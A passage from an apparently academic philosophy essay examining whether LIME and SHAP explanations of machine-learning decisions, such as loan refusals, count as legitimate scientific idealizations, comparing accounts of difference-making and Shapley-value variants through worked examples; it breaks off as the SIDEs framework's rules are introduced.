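Ribeiro and colleagues described a classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies in photographs. LIME showed that the classifier was relying on the snow in the background, because the wolves in the training photographs tended to be standing in snow. Fleisher takes explanations like this as examples of flagging. LIME grays out the image regions it scores as unimportant, or gives a feature in a loan application a score of zero. If it grays out the animal, the developer learns that the animal made no difference.

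Sullivan summarizes Fleisher as saying that these methods flag difference-makers. Strictly speaking, a flag marks a factor that makes *no* difference, and the difference-makers are the factors left unflagged. The distinction matters because an explanation can gray out a patch that mattered or leave visible a patch that didn't, and flagging concerns only the gray patches.

A philosopher might object that LIME's zeros are unlike those in physics. The strength of a force can take a range of values, and a physicist who sets it to zero moves it to the end of that range. The idealized model is then a special case of the accurate one. No quantity in a neural network can be adjusted this way to turn the network into a LIME surrogate. Fleisher answers in a footnote that Strevens does not require such a quantity, and gives examples of flagging that lack one. This seems right, and the geneticists' infinite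 population is an example.

A more awkward problem is that a score of zero can mean several things. If the bank's model ignores postcode, a zero for postcode is true, so there is no idealization. If postcode has a tiny effect, the zero is slightly false but reasonably flags that postcode hardly matters. If postcode has a large effect, the zero is a mistake. LIME can make this mistake when its limit on explanation length excludes a feature that mattered. When physicists set the forces between gas molecules to zero, the zero works as a flag because everybody knows that molecules do interact. Hardly anybody knows the bank's model well enough to recognize a zero as deliberately false, and lay readers may not take it as a flag at all.

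### Vampire bats and causal patterns

The third sign comes from Potochnik, who notes that many causes contribute to any event, so scientists look for *causal patterns*, regularities in how one thing changes with another. These patterns hold only under certain conditions and may have exceptions even then. A single event fits many of them. For example, if someone leaves a can of hairspray in a car on a hot day, the pressure in the can rises with the temperature, as the ideal gas law describes, and the car is hot because sunlight enters through the windows more easily than heat radiation gets out. Which pattern explains what happened to the can depends on what we want to know.

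On this view, a falsehood is acceptable if its inaccuracy doesn't matter for the purpose at hand. Potochnik therefore lets scientists idealize away even difference-makers, which Strevens does not. In her example, a biologist who wants to know how natural selection produced a trait may ignore drift even if it affected the result, but only if it did not swamp selection.

Fleisher borrows one of Potochnik's examples, a model of food sharing among vampire bats. The bats need to feed every night, and when one fails to find food, others feed it regurgitated blood. This is puzzling, because natural selection seems to favor bats that accept blood and never give any. In 1984 the biologist Gerald Wilkinson explained the sharing with an *iterated prisoner's dilemma*, a game that two players play repeatedly. In any single round, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, but both do better if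 both cooperate than if both refuse.

Some made-up numbers show how the explanation works. Suppose that in each round both bats can share, and that sharing costs the giver 1 unit and is worth 3 to the receiver. If they meet only once, refusing is better whatever the other bat does. But suppose that after every round there is a probability w that they meet again, and that both play *tit for tat*, sharing at first and then copying the other's last move. Each gains 2 per round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − w). A bat that always refuses gets 3 from a tit-for-tat partner in the first round and nothing afterward. Sharing therefore pays better if

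2/(1 − w) > 3, that is, if w > 1/3

So if the bats are likely enough to meet again, sharing can survive natural selection.

In the model, bats interact only in pairs, reproduce asexually and belong to an infinite population, none of which is true of real bats. Sexual reproduction and chance affect which traits spread among real bats, but the modeler leaves them out because their influence would make the effect of repeated meetings hard to see.

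Fleisher thinks LIME does something similar. A neural network contains a huge number of causal patterns, most of which involve internal units that mean nothing to an applicant. The applicant wants to know which factors led to the refusal and how to get a different answer next time. LIME concentrates on applications similar to the real one, so it may give no weight to a feature that would have to change enormously to alter the decision. In Fleisher's example, an applicant would find it more useful to hear about a small change in income than about an enormous change in the size and number of their loans.

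### A conflict with the minimalist standard

But the minimalist standard requires an explanation to include every difference-maker, and the bat model omits some by design. If LIME has the third sign and leaves out features that made a difference, it fails the standard too. The omission that Fleisher offers as evidence of good idealization would then be evidence against LIME being a *minimalist* idealization.

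Fleisher doesn't discuss this conflict. In a footnote, he sets aside the different kinds of idealization because he says the distinctions make no difference to his argument. He is right as far as rejecting P3 goes, since that only requires that falsehoods of some kind can give understanding. But the distinctions do matter when we judge a particular explanation, because leaving out a difference-maker may be fine by Potochnik's standard but is a failure by Strevens's.

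Sullivan reads Fleisher's argument as minimalist, and there is support for that. The second sign comes partly from Strevens, and *Idealization and Explainable AI*, a 2022 conference abstract by Fleisher, describes LIME as eliminating information about "causally unimportant features". But Fleisher's account of understanding and the third sign both come mainly from Potochnik. He is probably best read as defending idealization in general, and Sullivan as testing one version of it.

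The second and third signs also conflict. If a score of zero can mean either that a feature made no difference or that we chose to ignore the difference it made, a reader can't conclude from the zero that the feature was irrelevant.

### Asking only about small changes

Changing the question can remove the conflict, because which factors count as difference-makers depends on the question. If we ask only which *small* changes to the application would alter the output, a factor that matters only when it changes a lot is not a difference-maker, so LIME could leave it out and still meet the minimalist standard.

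*Explaining Explanations in AI*, by Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), gives an example of how this could work. You believe a creature is a bee because someone told you it has six legs and four wings. If you then hear it has three wings, you will assume it lost one and still think it is a bee. If you hear it has two, you may decide it is a fly. The number of wings therefore makes a difference to your belief only if the question covers the loss of two wings rather than one.

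The repair is legitimate, but it comes at a price. The first cost is that somebody must say how small is small. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) illustrates the problem with several straight-line fits to one score curve, all centered on the same point, which differ because they cover different ranges. The effect is easy to reproduce. Let a risk score vary with debt as

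s = x³ − x

where x is the change from the applicant's present debt, in some convenient unit. If we fit a straight line by least squares to all the points within a distance h of the applicant, its slope is

3h²/5 − 1

With h = 0.5 the slope is −0.85, so more debt seems to lower the risk, but with h = 2 it is +1.4, so more debt seems to raise it. Each slope fairly describes which way the score tends to move over its own range. The repair works if the question determines the range, for instance because the applicant could realistically change their debt by half a unit, but not if an analyst picks a kernel width out of habit and that determines the range.

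LIME's on-off switches are another difficulty. Fleisher describes LIME as making small changes to the input, but the version with switches counts a variant as close to the original if few features are off, even if those features have changed a lot. Switching off a salary, for instance, means replacing it with a different one, and Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that it is unclear which one to use. A question about small changes calls for a version of LIME that samples salaries close to the applicant's own.

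The narrower question also has no useful answer for many people. If the bank refused someone by a wide margin, no small change would have reversed the decision, so no feature makes a difference to it within the chosen range. The applicant still wants to know why they didn't get the loan. LIME can report how small changes would move the underlying score, but that explains the score rather than the decision. So the repair helps most with applicants who only just missed out, and even for them it replaces the question of why the bank refused them with the question of what they could have changed slightly.

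### Distortions that spread through the whole model

Strevens and Potochnik both assume that we can separate an idealized model's accurate parts from its false ones. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, denies that this is generally possible. He argues that the usual defense of idealization depends on this separation, and also assumes that the false parts distort only what is irrelevant. But in many of the best scientific models, scientists need the false assumptions to use the mathematics at all, so those assumptions affect everything the model represents. Rice calls this *holistic distortion*. He thinks that weaker views such as Potochnik's face the same problem, because they still require a model to pick out the important causes and get them roughly right.

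Rice's first example is the ideal gas law. One derivation uses a bell curve for the molecules' velocities, which requires the velocities to be independent and the molecules not to interact. Rice says that without those assumptions, the mathematics no longer applies and no accurate part is left.

I­n the case of gases, this seems overstated. The virial equation's corrections leave the original term as it was, so physicists can see what the false assumption contributes. Rice's objection works better against LIME. For the bank that refuses only high debt combined with low income, LIME's surrogate with equal weights is

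−0.25 + 0.5 · debt + 0.5 · income

where debt is 1 if the applicant's high debt is present, and income is 1 if their low income is. To correct the false assumption that the two contribute separately, we can add a term for their product and fit the model again. The result is

0 + 0 · debt + 0 · income + 1 · debt · income

This matches the bank's model exactly, but the separate coefficient for debt has gone from 0.5 to zero. The 0.5 existed only because the surrogate had to be a sum, so it was not an accurate measurement with a separate error.

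Debt and income still matter after the correction, and postcode still doesn't, so the list of relevant features is unchanged. In this example, Rice's objection counts against treating the scores as accurate amounts, but much less against treating the explanation as a list of what was relevant.

A defender of LIME can also reply that the bank's customers want to know how the model's output depends on its input, not how the model works inside. A surrogate could get that dependence right while computing the output in a completely different way. Rice's own positive view supports this reply, since he thinks a thoroughly distorted model can still explain if it shares the relevant patterns of dependence with the real system. For example, an ideal gas differs greatly from a real gas in its details, but it correctly shows how pressure would change if the temperature changed. Similarly, Hatherley,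 Munch and Bjerring (2025) argue in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that post hoc explanations can improve users' functional understanding of a system without replicating its exact reasoning.

This is a good answer to P1, but it doesn't fully answer P2, because a linear surrogate can misrepresent the dependence itself as well as the machinery behind it. In the LIME surrogate with the narrower neighbourhood, debt scores 0.9. If we clear the applicant's debt, the surrogate's output falls from 0.99 to 0.09, close to the real drop from 1 to 0. If we instead give high debt to someone with a good income, the surrogate's output rises by the same 0.9, though the bank's model would still approve them. The reply therefore applies to the linear form only where the surrogate gets the dependence about right. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) sets a similar condition: researchers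 can gain scientific insight without seeing a model's full mechanism, provided that they acknowledge that the explanations are approximations and test them rigorously.

### The opposite lesson from the same comparison

Mittelstadt and colleagues compared surrogates to scientific models before Fleisher did, and they think the comparison shows that surrogates often make bad explanations. Engineers can safely use Newtonian physics because they know roughly where it stops being accurate. A person who receives an approximation without knowing its limits may not understand it or, worse, may be misled. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that to trust an approximation, people must know where it is reliable, where it fails and where its reliability is uncertain. They said researchers in explainable AI generally avoided the work of finding this out.

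Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that surrogates are useful to experts, for instance when debugging a model. For people affected by a decision, they prefer contrastive explanations, such as "If your debt had been this much lower, you would have got the loan." One can check such a statement directly against the black-box model, so it needs no approximation. But it describes only one alternative, which may not be the one the applicant cares about.

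Fleisher replies in a footnote that the philosophical work on idealization shows these worries about scientific models to be misplaced. This reply is too quick, because he says himself that the ideal gas law is so useful partly because its limits are well understood, whereas a chart of LIME scores usually comes with no comparable information. Mittelstadt and colleagues have the stronger argument about how people use surrogates, but Fleisher is right that the problem isn't inherent to surrogates. Developers could test where an explanation holds and report the result along with the scores.

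### What the argument needs for SHAP

Fleisher argues almost entirely from LIME, though Sullivan applies the argument to both methods. The point about simplification extends to SHAP most easily, since SHAP's surrogate is also a sum. That sum is often longer than LIME's, because SHAP scores every feature and has no built-in limit on their number. An explanation of a decision based on 200 features has 200 scores, unless someone shows only the largest.

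The claim that these explanations contain flagging idealizations needs more argument. LIME can leave out a feature to keep the explanation short, but SHAP doesn't deliberately set anything to zero. In the loan example, postcode's SHAP score of zero is useful information, but it is true, and a true statement can't be a flagging idealization. A defender could point to reports that hide small scores, but the flag would then come from the report's designer, who would need to show that small scores go with unimportant features.

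The third sign needs a different argument for SHAP. Fleisher relies on LIME's focus on applications close to the real one. SHAP has no such focus, so narrowing the question to small changes doesn't help. The natural substitute is to ask why this applicant got one output when the baseline applicant got another. SHAP could then count as focusing on the causal patterns that separate the two.

Whether that focus is useful depends on the baseline. Mittelstadt and colleagues give an example from image classifiers. If the baseline is a plain gray image, the gray parts of a photograph seem to have no effect, because replacing gray with gray changes nothing. If the baseline is a blurred copy of the photograph, the classifier seems to use only fine texture, because blurring keeps the colors. The two explanations differ even though the classifier and the photograph are the same. For a loan decision,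 a defender of SHAP would have to say why the applicant should care about a comparison with the chosen baseline. The sensible baseline might be an average customer for one purpose and someone the bank barely approved for another.

### Fleisher's concession

Even if LIME and SHAP explanations are the right kind of thing to be idealized models, any given one might be a plausible story that misrepresents the bank's model. Fleisher answers that models of bat evolution or the climate raise the same worry, and that we should judge surrogates as we judge those, by how well they fit the evidence and what they predict. Surrogates are in one way easier to test, because anyone with access to the bank's model can try it on as many made-up applications as they like, whereas a biologist can't rerun the evolution of vampire bats.

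Fleisher did not carry out such tests, and Sullivan notes that he argues about what the methods aim to do without showing that they do it. Fleisher concludes that there is no reason in principle why post hoc explanations must fail, but admits that many current uses may not be well supported, since the methods often disagree with one another and people can deliberately fool some of them. He says successful uses "may (or may not) be relatively rare at the moment."

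## Whether attribution scores measure difference-making

The minimalist standard requires an explanation to keep every difference-maker. So far, "difference-maker" has meant whatever survives Strevens's removal procedure, but philosophers have other definitions, and Sullivan argues that anyone testing LIME or SHAP must first choose one. The choice matters because a feature of an application can make a difference under one definition but not under another.

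Two loan rules illustrate this. Under the AND rule, used in the earlier examples, the bank refuses an applicant only if debt is high and income is low. Under the OR rule, it refuses if either condition holds. Our applicant has both high debt and low income, so both rules lead to a refusal. The applicant could reverse the refusal by fixing either problem under AND, but would have to fix both under OR.

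### Four definitions

By Strevens's definition, high debt and low income both make a difference to a refusal under the AND rule, because the refusal no longer follows if we remove either one. Under the OR rule, each entails the refusal on its own. We can therefore remove either one but not both, and which one remains depends on which we try removing first.

David Lewis based his theory of causation on *counterfactual dependence*. We consider the nearest possible world in which the applicant's debt is not high, the one otherwise most like ours, and check whether the bank still refuses. Under AND it does not refuse, so debt made a difference. Under OR it still refuses, because income is still low. Changing only income under OR also leaves the refusal in place, so by this test neither feature made a difference, which is hard to accept.

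Woodward's definition, which Fleisher uses, concerns *interventions*, changes that set one variable and affect other things only through it. According to Blanchard's (2020) summary in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, an adequate explanation must correctly describe how the outcome would respond to interventions, including at least one that would have changed it. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, applies this idea to a model that diagnoses a patient with a rare disease. If we lower only the heart rate in the patient's record and the diagnosis disappears, heart rate was causally responsible for the diagnosis. Interventions are difficult in medicine, but intervening on a classifier only requires typing in a different number.

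Lewis and Woodward can disagree about whether an exact value made a difference. Suppose "high" debt starts at 20,000 and the applicant owes 25,000. In the nearest world where they don't owe exactly 25,000, they might owe 24,999, and the bank still refuses. So the refusal doesn't depend, in Lewis's sense, on the exact figure. Woodward requires only that some other value, such as 10,000, would have changed the outcome. This disagreement disappears if we describe the debt only as high or not high.

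Like Lewis's test, the basic interventionist test has trouble with OR, and Blanchard notes that it doesn't cover cases where either of two causes is enough on its own. The usual repair lets us change background conditions too. If we first give the applicant a good income and hold it fixed, the debt decides the outcome, so debt counts as a cause.

On the fourth definition, a factor makes a difference if it raises the *probability* of the outcome. Bhogal argues in *Difference-making and Deterministic Chance* that philosophers who defend high-level explanations by appeal to difference-making need some kind of chance that is compatible with determinism. A deterministic classifier refuses our applicant every time, but we can get probabilities by choosing a population of applications. Suppose half of them have high debt and, independently, half have low income. High debt then raises the probability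 of refusal by the same amount in both cases, from 0 to 1/2 under AND and from 1/2 to 1 under OR.

| Test applied to the applicant's high debt | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Does it entail refusal without low income? | No | Yes |
| Would the bank have approved the applicant without it? | Yes | No |
| Could it decide the outcome if income were different? | No | Yes |
| How much does it raise the probability of refusal? | 1/2 | 1/2 |

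### Minimal sufficient sets

Strevens's procedure has a close counterpart in computer science. For a given application, researchers look for a set of features that, when fixed at the applicant's values, guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. No smaller part of the set may do the same. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) gives this definition and explains that without the second requirement, the complete application would always qualify.

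Such a set is a *minimal sufficient set*. According to *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022), researchers first called it a PI explanation, after the "prime implicants" of logic, and later a *sufficient reason*. Others call it an *abductive explanation*. The idea is closely connected to Strevens's account. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) shows that, if we write the model out as logical statements, those statements and the set's feature values together entail the prediction. So if we run the removal procedure on the bank's rule and the facts in the application, we get a minimal sufficient set.

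The AND refusal has one such set, {debt, income}, and the OR refusal has two, {debt} and {income}. A set is "minimal" if no member can be removed from it, even if a smaller set exists. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) points out that one decision can have several of these sets, of different sizes. If a bank refuses anyone who has defaulted before, and also anyone with both high debt and low income, then an applicant with all three problems has two minimal sets, {default} and {debt, income}.

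We can also look for the smallest sets of features that could change the decision if their values were free to change. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) calls these *contrastive explanations*. For AND they are {debt} and {income}, and for OR there is only {debt, income}, which is the reverse of the result for sufficient sets. In general, each sufficient set contains at least one feature from every contrastive set, and removing any feature would make this false. The same holds with the two kinds of set swapped. We can therefore work out all the sets of one kind from all the sets of the other.

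None of this ranks the features, because a feature is either in a given set or not. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) calls a feature relevant if it is in at least one sufficient set. A chart of LIME or SHAP scores also gives every feature a size and a sign, but it can leave out how the features combine. Scores of 1/2 for debt and 1/2 for income don't show whether the two features form one sufficient set together or each form one alone. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can be non-zero for irrelevant features, so a non-zero score doesn't always identify a relevant one.

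A researcher could combine the sets into one statement. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) defines the *complete reason* for a decision as all its sufficient reasons joined by "or". For the OR refusal, that is "debt is high or income is low". Strevens's cohesion condition may rule out this statement if the two routes to refusal are too different. But leaving out the income route would hide from the applicant that fixing their debt won't be enough.

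Minimal sufficient sets also have the problem Hall raised about idle backups. Suppose the bank's program checks debt first and, if it is high, refuses the applicant without reading their income. The program still follows the OR rule, so {income} is a minimal sufficient set, although income had no part in this refusal. The sets depend only on which inputs lead to which outputs. That is acceptable for an applicant who wants to know how the decision depended on the application, but not for an engineer who wants to know which lines of code ran. LIME and SHAP have the same limitation, because they too only query the model.

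### How specific a feature should be

Strevens's procedure also makes the remaining statements less specific, replacing a rock's exact weight with "heavy enough". Formal methods can do something similar. In an example from *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (2023), a classifier labels a patient, Susan, as susceptible to a disease, and one sufficient reason is that she is 55 or over and has blood type A. Her exact age within that range doesn't matter.

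LIME's features for tables often take this form too. LIME can sort numerical values into bins and treat each bin as a feature that is either present or absent, so a report might list "income under 40,000" instead of "income 22,000". This resembles Strevens's step, but LIME's bins usually come from the data, for example by cutting incomes into four equally large groups, so they may not match the cutoffs in the model.

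Suppose the bank's AND rule refuses applicants who have high debt and an income below 30,000. Then the bin "income under 40,000" is too general, because someone with high debt and an income of 35,000 would get the loan. If the cutoff is instead 50,000, the bin is too specific. Applicants with high debt who earn between 40,000 and 50,000 would also be refused, but the bin leaves them out, so an applicant might wrongly conclude that earning 41,000 would help.

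Blanchard illustrates the same fault with a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. If we say it pecked because it saw something scarlet, we suggest it would have ignored crimson. "Red" is better because it matches what the pecking depends on. But an explanation can be too general as well. If the pigeon would also have pecked when tickled or offered food, "it saw red, or someone tickled it, or someone offered it food" is true but unhelpful. According to Blanchard, this is because it does a poor job of identifying what we could have changed to get a different outcome.

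That reason applies to software, but Strevens's appeal to physical similarity doesn't. If a refusal letter listed every way an application could be refused, the applicant wouldn't know which part to change.

### What the scores cannot tell apart

Under the AND rule, debt and income each got a SHAP score of 1/2. Under OR, each changes the output only when it comes before the other, which happens in half of the possible orders, so each score is again 1/2. The applicant's two refusals have identical SHAP explanations, although both features are necessary under AND and each is sufficient under OR.

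LIME's coefficient for debt is p under the AND rule, where p is the probability that a feature is switched on in the weighted sample. Under the OR rule it is 1 − p, because high debt changes the output only when low income is switched off. Without locality weighting, p is 0.5 and the two rules get the same score, but in a narrower neighbourhood their scores differ.

| Score for the applicant's high debt | AND rule | OR rule |
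|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, no locality | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, p = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A narrow LIME explanation can distinguish the rules, but it has the same problem as Lewis's test. Near the applicant, fixing one problem doesn't reverse an OR refusal, so debt and income both get scores close to zero, as postcode does. The refusal shows up instead in the surrogate's intercept, which is 0.81 when p is 0.9. Someone who looks only at the feature bars would think that hardly anything in the application mattered.

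SHAP ties AND and OR because Shapley values are always the same for a rule of this kind and its mirror, the rule we get by swapping "and" and "or". If we add the features in a certain order under one rule, each feature makes the same change as it would under the mirror rule with the order reversed. Shapley values average over all orders, including the reverse of each, so the two rules have the same averages.

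*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a beetle species that grows long wings if it lives at certain temperatures and has at least one of two mutations. The philosopher Peter Lipton held that temperature is the better explanation, because long wings require the right temperature but not any particular mutation. Kumar and colleagues conclude that dividing the credit among the three factors conflicts with how people explain things.

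The objection looks partly right. For a beetle with both mutations, temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation 1/6, so SHAP does give the necessary factor more weight. For a beetle with only one mutation, temperature and the mutation get 1/2 each, and the scores no longer reflect Lipton's preference. The bank's rule is more troubling. It refuses anyone with a past default, or with both high debt and low income, which is the beetle rule with "and" and "or" exchanged. An applicant with all three problems therefore gets 2/3 for the default and 1/6 each for debt and income. The default gets the same score as temperature did, even though it is sufficient for refusal rather than necessary, so a reader can't tell from a score of 2/3 whether a factor was necessary or sufficient.

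The scores can also mislead about the effect of changing a feature. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. If there are two features with values 1 and 10, the output is 10 and SHAP gives each feature 5. But raising the first by one unit adds 10 to the output, and raising the second by one unit adds only 1. In another of their examples, the output is

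f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

where x follows a bell curve centered on 0 with a variance of 1. The average output is 0, so a person with x = 1 gets the maximum output of 2 and a SHAP score of 2 for x. They might take the positive score as a reason to raise x, which would lower the output. The score correctly compares this person with the average, but it isn't advice.

### Measuring necessity and sufficiency separately

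One remedy is to report two numbers. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, define the probability that a factor c is sufficient for an output y, and the probability that it is necessary, as

PS = P(output is y | c holds)

PN = P(c holds | output is y)

Both depend on the population of inputs, which they call the *context*. If all four combinations of debt and income are equally common, the numbers for high debt are:

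| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of sufficiency | 1/2 | 1 |
| Probability of necessity | 1 | 2/3 |

The two rules can now be told apart. PN measures what share of all refusals involve high debt. Under OR, three combinations lead to refusal and two of them include high debt, so PN is 2/3, even though our applicant could have lost their high debt and still been refused.

Watson and colleagues also prove that v(S), the output with only the features in S present, is the probability that those features are sufficient for the decision. A Shapley value is therefore the average amount by which adding a feature to a randomly chosen set of other features raises this probability. This explains why SHAP seems to measure something relevant even though it doesn't identify sufficient sets. A feature can raise the probability a lot on average without belonging to the particular set that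 would guarantee this decision.

Their own method, LENS, searches for sets whose probability of sufficiency passes a threshold and keeps only those with no better alternative, such as a smaller set that also passes. In one example, a film-review classifier wrongly labeled "read book forget movie" as positive. LENS found that "read", "forget" and "movie" were jointly sufficient for that label and that replacing any one of them with "plate" made the label negative, so the three words work like an AND rule.

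They also compared LENS with SHAP on a German credit data set and a set of spam and non-spam emails. For each size from one to nine features, they measured how sufficient SHAP's top-ranked features and the best LENS set of that size were for the model's prediction. The LENS set did better at every size. This is expected, since LENS searches for sufficiency and SHAP doesn't, but it confirms that taking the top features from a SHAP ranking is not the best way to find a sufficient set.

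LENS is impractical when there are many features, because it goes through every possible set of them. Watson and colleagues suggest grouping raw inputs into a few meaningful parts. For example, they described each email by about ten components, such as the sender and the subject line. They regard such grouping as an advantage, because people can't use explanations with dozens of factors.

Sullivan objects that sufficiency is an ideal for explanations, and that the norms for explanations are distinct from the norms for idealizations. That is right in general, but the two sets of norms are hard to separate here because Strevens's standard allows a distortion only if it does not distort the difference-makers, and his notion of a difference-maker comes from his theory of explanation.

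### When one feature stands in for another

So far the features have varied independently. When they don't, whether the scores measure difference-making also depends on how SHAP fills in the features it treats as absent. Suppose a model uses only feature A and outputs its value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The data also contain a feature B, which is always equal to A. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the SHAP scores for A and B must sum to 0.5.

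Suppose a model outputs A and ignores B, and the two features always match, with 0 and 1 equally likely. *Conditional* Shapley values fill in absent features with values that are plausible given the present ones. If only B is present and equals 1, A must also be 1, so the expected output is 1. Whichever feature is added first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each gets 0.25. *Interventional* Shapley values fill in absent features without regard to the present ones. If only B is present, A is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the expected output stays at 0.5. A therefore gets the whole 0.5 and B gets 0.

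The example comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They think the conditional answer is a mistake, because the model doesn't use B. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. In the real world, B may be tied to A, but we can enter any B we like and leave A as it is. The entered numbers cause the output, so treating a feature as absent should mean intervening on those numbers. They conclude that the official definition of SHAP, which gives conditional values, is wrong and that Kernel SHAP's usual shortcut is right.

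Janzing and colleagues support this with tests on linear models, in which the interventional values came closer to each feature's true contribution. But they define the true contribution as the feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is already the interventional answer. The tests therefore show that the software computes interventional values correctly, but their argument about causes still has to show that those values are the right measure of contribution.

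Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the interventional and conditional versions are both legitimate, but for different purposes. For the case of an applicant who wants to know why a bank refused them, they trained a model to predict defaults using records from an online lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by score, then set up to ten of them, one at a time in that order, to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. The conditional version gives credit to features that the model doesn't use, and changing those features has no effect on the prediction.

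Their other case comes from cancer research. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A sparse linear model tends to pick one gene from a group that vary together and ignore the others. The conditional values spread the credit over the group and recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional values did. A biologist choosing genes to study in the laboratory would prefer the conditional ranking, because it is the disease they want to understand rather than one model of it.

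This matches the distinction between the model-model question and the model-world question. If we want to know what made a difference to the bank's model, B made none, and the interventional answer is the better one. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that the interventional approach takes the model out of the setting where people use it, which makes its effect on real populations harder to judge. This is a serious objection when the concern is discrimination. If a bank removes race from its data but keeps postcode, an interventional score for race would be zero however closely the two are correlated. Chen and colleagues agree that conditional values can help expose this kind of hidden dependence. But they don't show what made a difference to the model, and a bank should not present them as the reason for a refusal.

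Kumar and colleagues are more pessimistic and call the choice a catch-22. The conditional version's scores depend on which columns the analyst includes. Suppose again that half of applicants have high debt and half have low income, independently, and that the bank uses the AND rule. Debt and income each get 0.375. Now suppose the data record income twice. The model's output is the same as before for every real applicant, but debt gets about 0.42 and each income column about 0.17, so a clerical duplication has broken the tie and put debt clearly ahead.

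The interventional version avoids this problem with unused copies, but it relies on the made-up applicants that critics of LIME and SHAP object to, and some of these applicants are impossible. If one column is the ratio of debt to income, SHAP may combine a debt of 10,000 and an income of 50,000 with a ratio of 3.

Chen and colleagues, writing partly in reply to Kumar and colleagues, deny that having two versions is a flaw in Shapley values. They are right that a question about the model and a question about the world can have different answers. But their reply doesn't remove the impossible inputs, and they admit that the best case is when the features are independent. The matter is still open, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the choice as a source of controversy.

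*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version, which counts the effects a feature has through other features in the real world. In the copy example, the scores depend on which feature causes the other. If A causes B, changing B in the world doesn't change A, so B gets 0. If B causes A, each gets 0.25. This version requires causal knowledge that the model doesn't provide.

Switching from scores to minimal sufficient sets doesn't avoid the problem. If every combination of A and B counts as possible, the only minimal sufficient set is {A}. If only combinations in which A and B match count, {B} is sufficient too. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) describes a company that uses a classifier to choose students for interviews. One student gets an interview for having taken Probability and Artificial Intelligence but not Logic. Excluding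 combinations of courses that can't occur makes Probability redundant in that reason. Every definition of difference-making depends on which alternatives count as possible, and SHAP's baseline is one way of specifying them.

### Which definition each score follows

Strevens (2020) asks what a model may safely omit or simplify when people will use it to make predictions and base decisions on them. He concludes that the right notion of difference-making for this purpose is also the right one for explanation. Chen and colleagues' position is compatible with this, even though their two cases involve different purposes. The applicant and the biologist may be applying the same notion of difference-making to different things, the applicant to the bank's model and the biologist to a disease.

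Neither LIME nor SHAP follows Strevens's notion of difference-making, because neither tests whether a set of features guarantees the decision. If features are switched on and off independently and the explanation can include any number of them, LIME's coefficient for a feature equals the amount by which that feature raises the average output in the weighted neighbourhood. For a yes-or-no decision, the average output is the probability of refusal. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the coefficient comes to agree with Lewis's test and the basic version of Woodward's.

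Interventional SHAP is closer to the repaired version of Woodward's test, which lets us change the background first. In half of the orders, SHAP adds the applicant's high debt while income still has its baseline value, so debt gets credit under the OR rule. But SHAP averages over all the backgrounds, so the score doesn't show in which of them the feature mattered. Conditional SHAP instead measures how much *learning* a feature's value would change the output we expect. This is a measure of evidence, and a feature can be good evidence about a decision without influencing it.

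These differences disappear when the model's output is a sum and the features are independent. Suppose a bank's risk score adds 0.3 for high debt and 0.2 for low income, and the baseline applicant has neither. An intervention that removes the high debt lowers the score by 0.3 whatever the income is. SHAP therefore also gives debt 0.3, as does LIME at any kernel width. Strevens's procedure gives no numbers, but it keeps both features because we need both to derive the exact score of 0.5.

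The agreement ends when the bank turns the score into a decision. The bank applies the AND rule if it refuses applicants who score 0.5 or more, and the OR rule if it refuses at 0.2 or more. If it refuses at 0.3 or more, debt alone decides, and low income makes no difference to this refusal by any of the four definitions. SHAP run on the score gives 0.3 for debt and 0.2 for income in all three cases. SHAP run on the decision gives debt 1 and income 0 in the last case, which is correct by every definition, but it gives the AND and OR refusals the same explanation.

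## Tests for a successful minimal idealization

Even with a definition of difference-making, we need a test of whether a particular explanation found the right features, and many people who use these methods don't have one. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and 44.1% said they had difficulty knowing how to check the quality of an explanation. They also used a language model to screen 617 recent research papers on explainability. The model classified 56% of the papers as claiming to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve.

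### The SIDEs framework

Sullivan's SIDEs framework is meant to separate successful idealizations from deceptive explanations. The first of its four phases covers the purpose of an explanation, such as helping a developer understand a model or telling an applicant how to get a loan. The second covers the idealization practice, meaning the kind of idealization and its justification. The third covers the ideals behind that practice and the rules that make them testable, and the fourth covers the explanation the user sees. An idealization fails if it falls short in any phase or if the phases don't fit together. For instance, an explanation might correctly identify what drove a loan refusal but still fail because the bank presents it as advice on what to change.

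Sullivan adopts the working hypothesis that LIME and SHAP are minimalist idealizations because researchers often describe their goal as finding the main difference-makers behind a decision. If the methods fail the tests, they fail only as minimalist idealizations and might still succeed as something else.

Sullivan also judges idealization separately from explanation. A surrogate could distort only what is irrelevant and still explain nothing to an applicant who doesn't understand the features it uses.

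For the third phase, Sullivan considers three rules:

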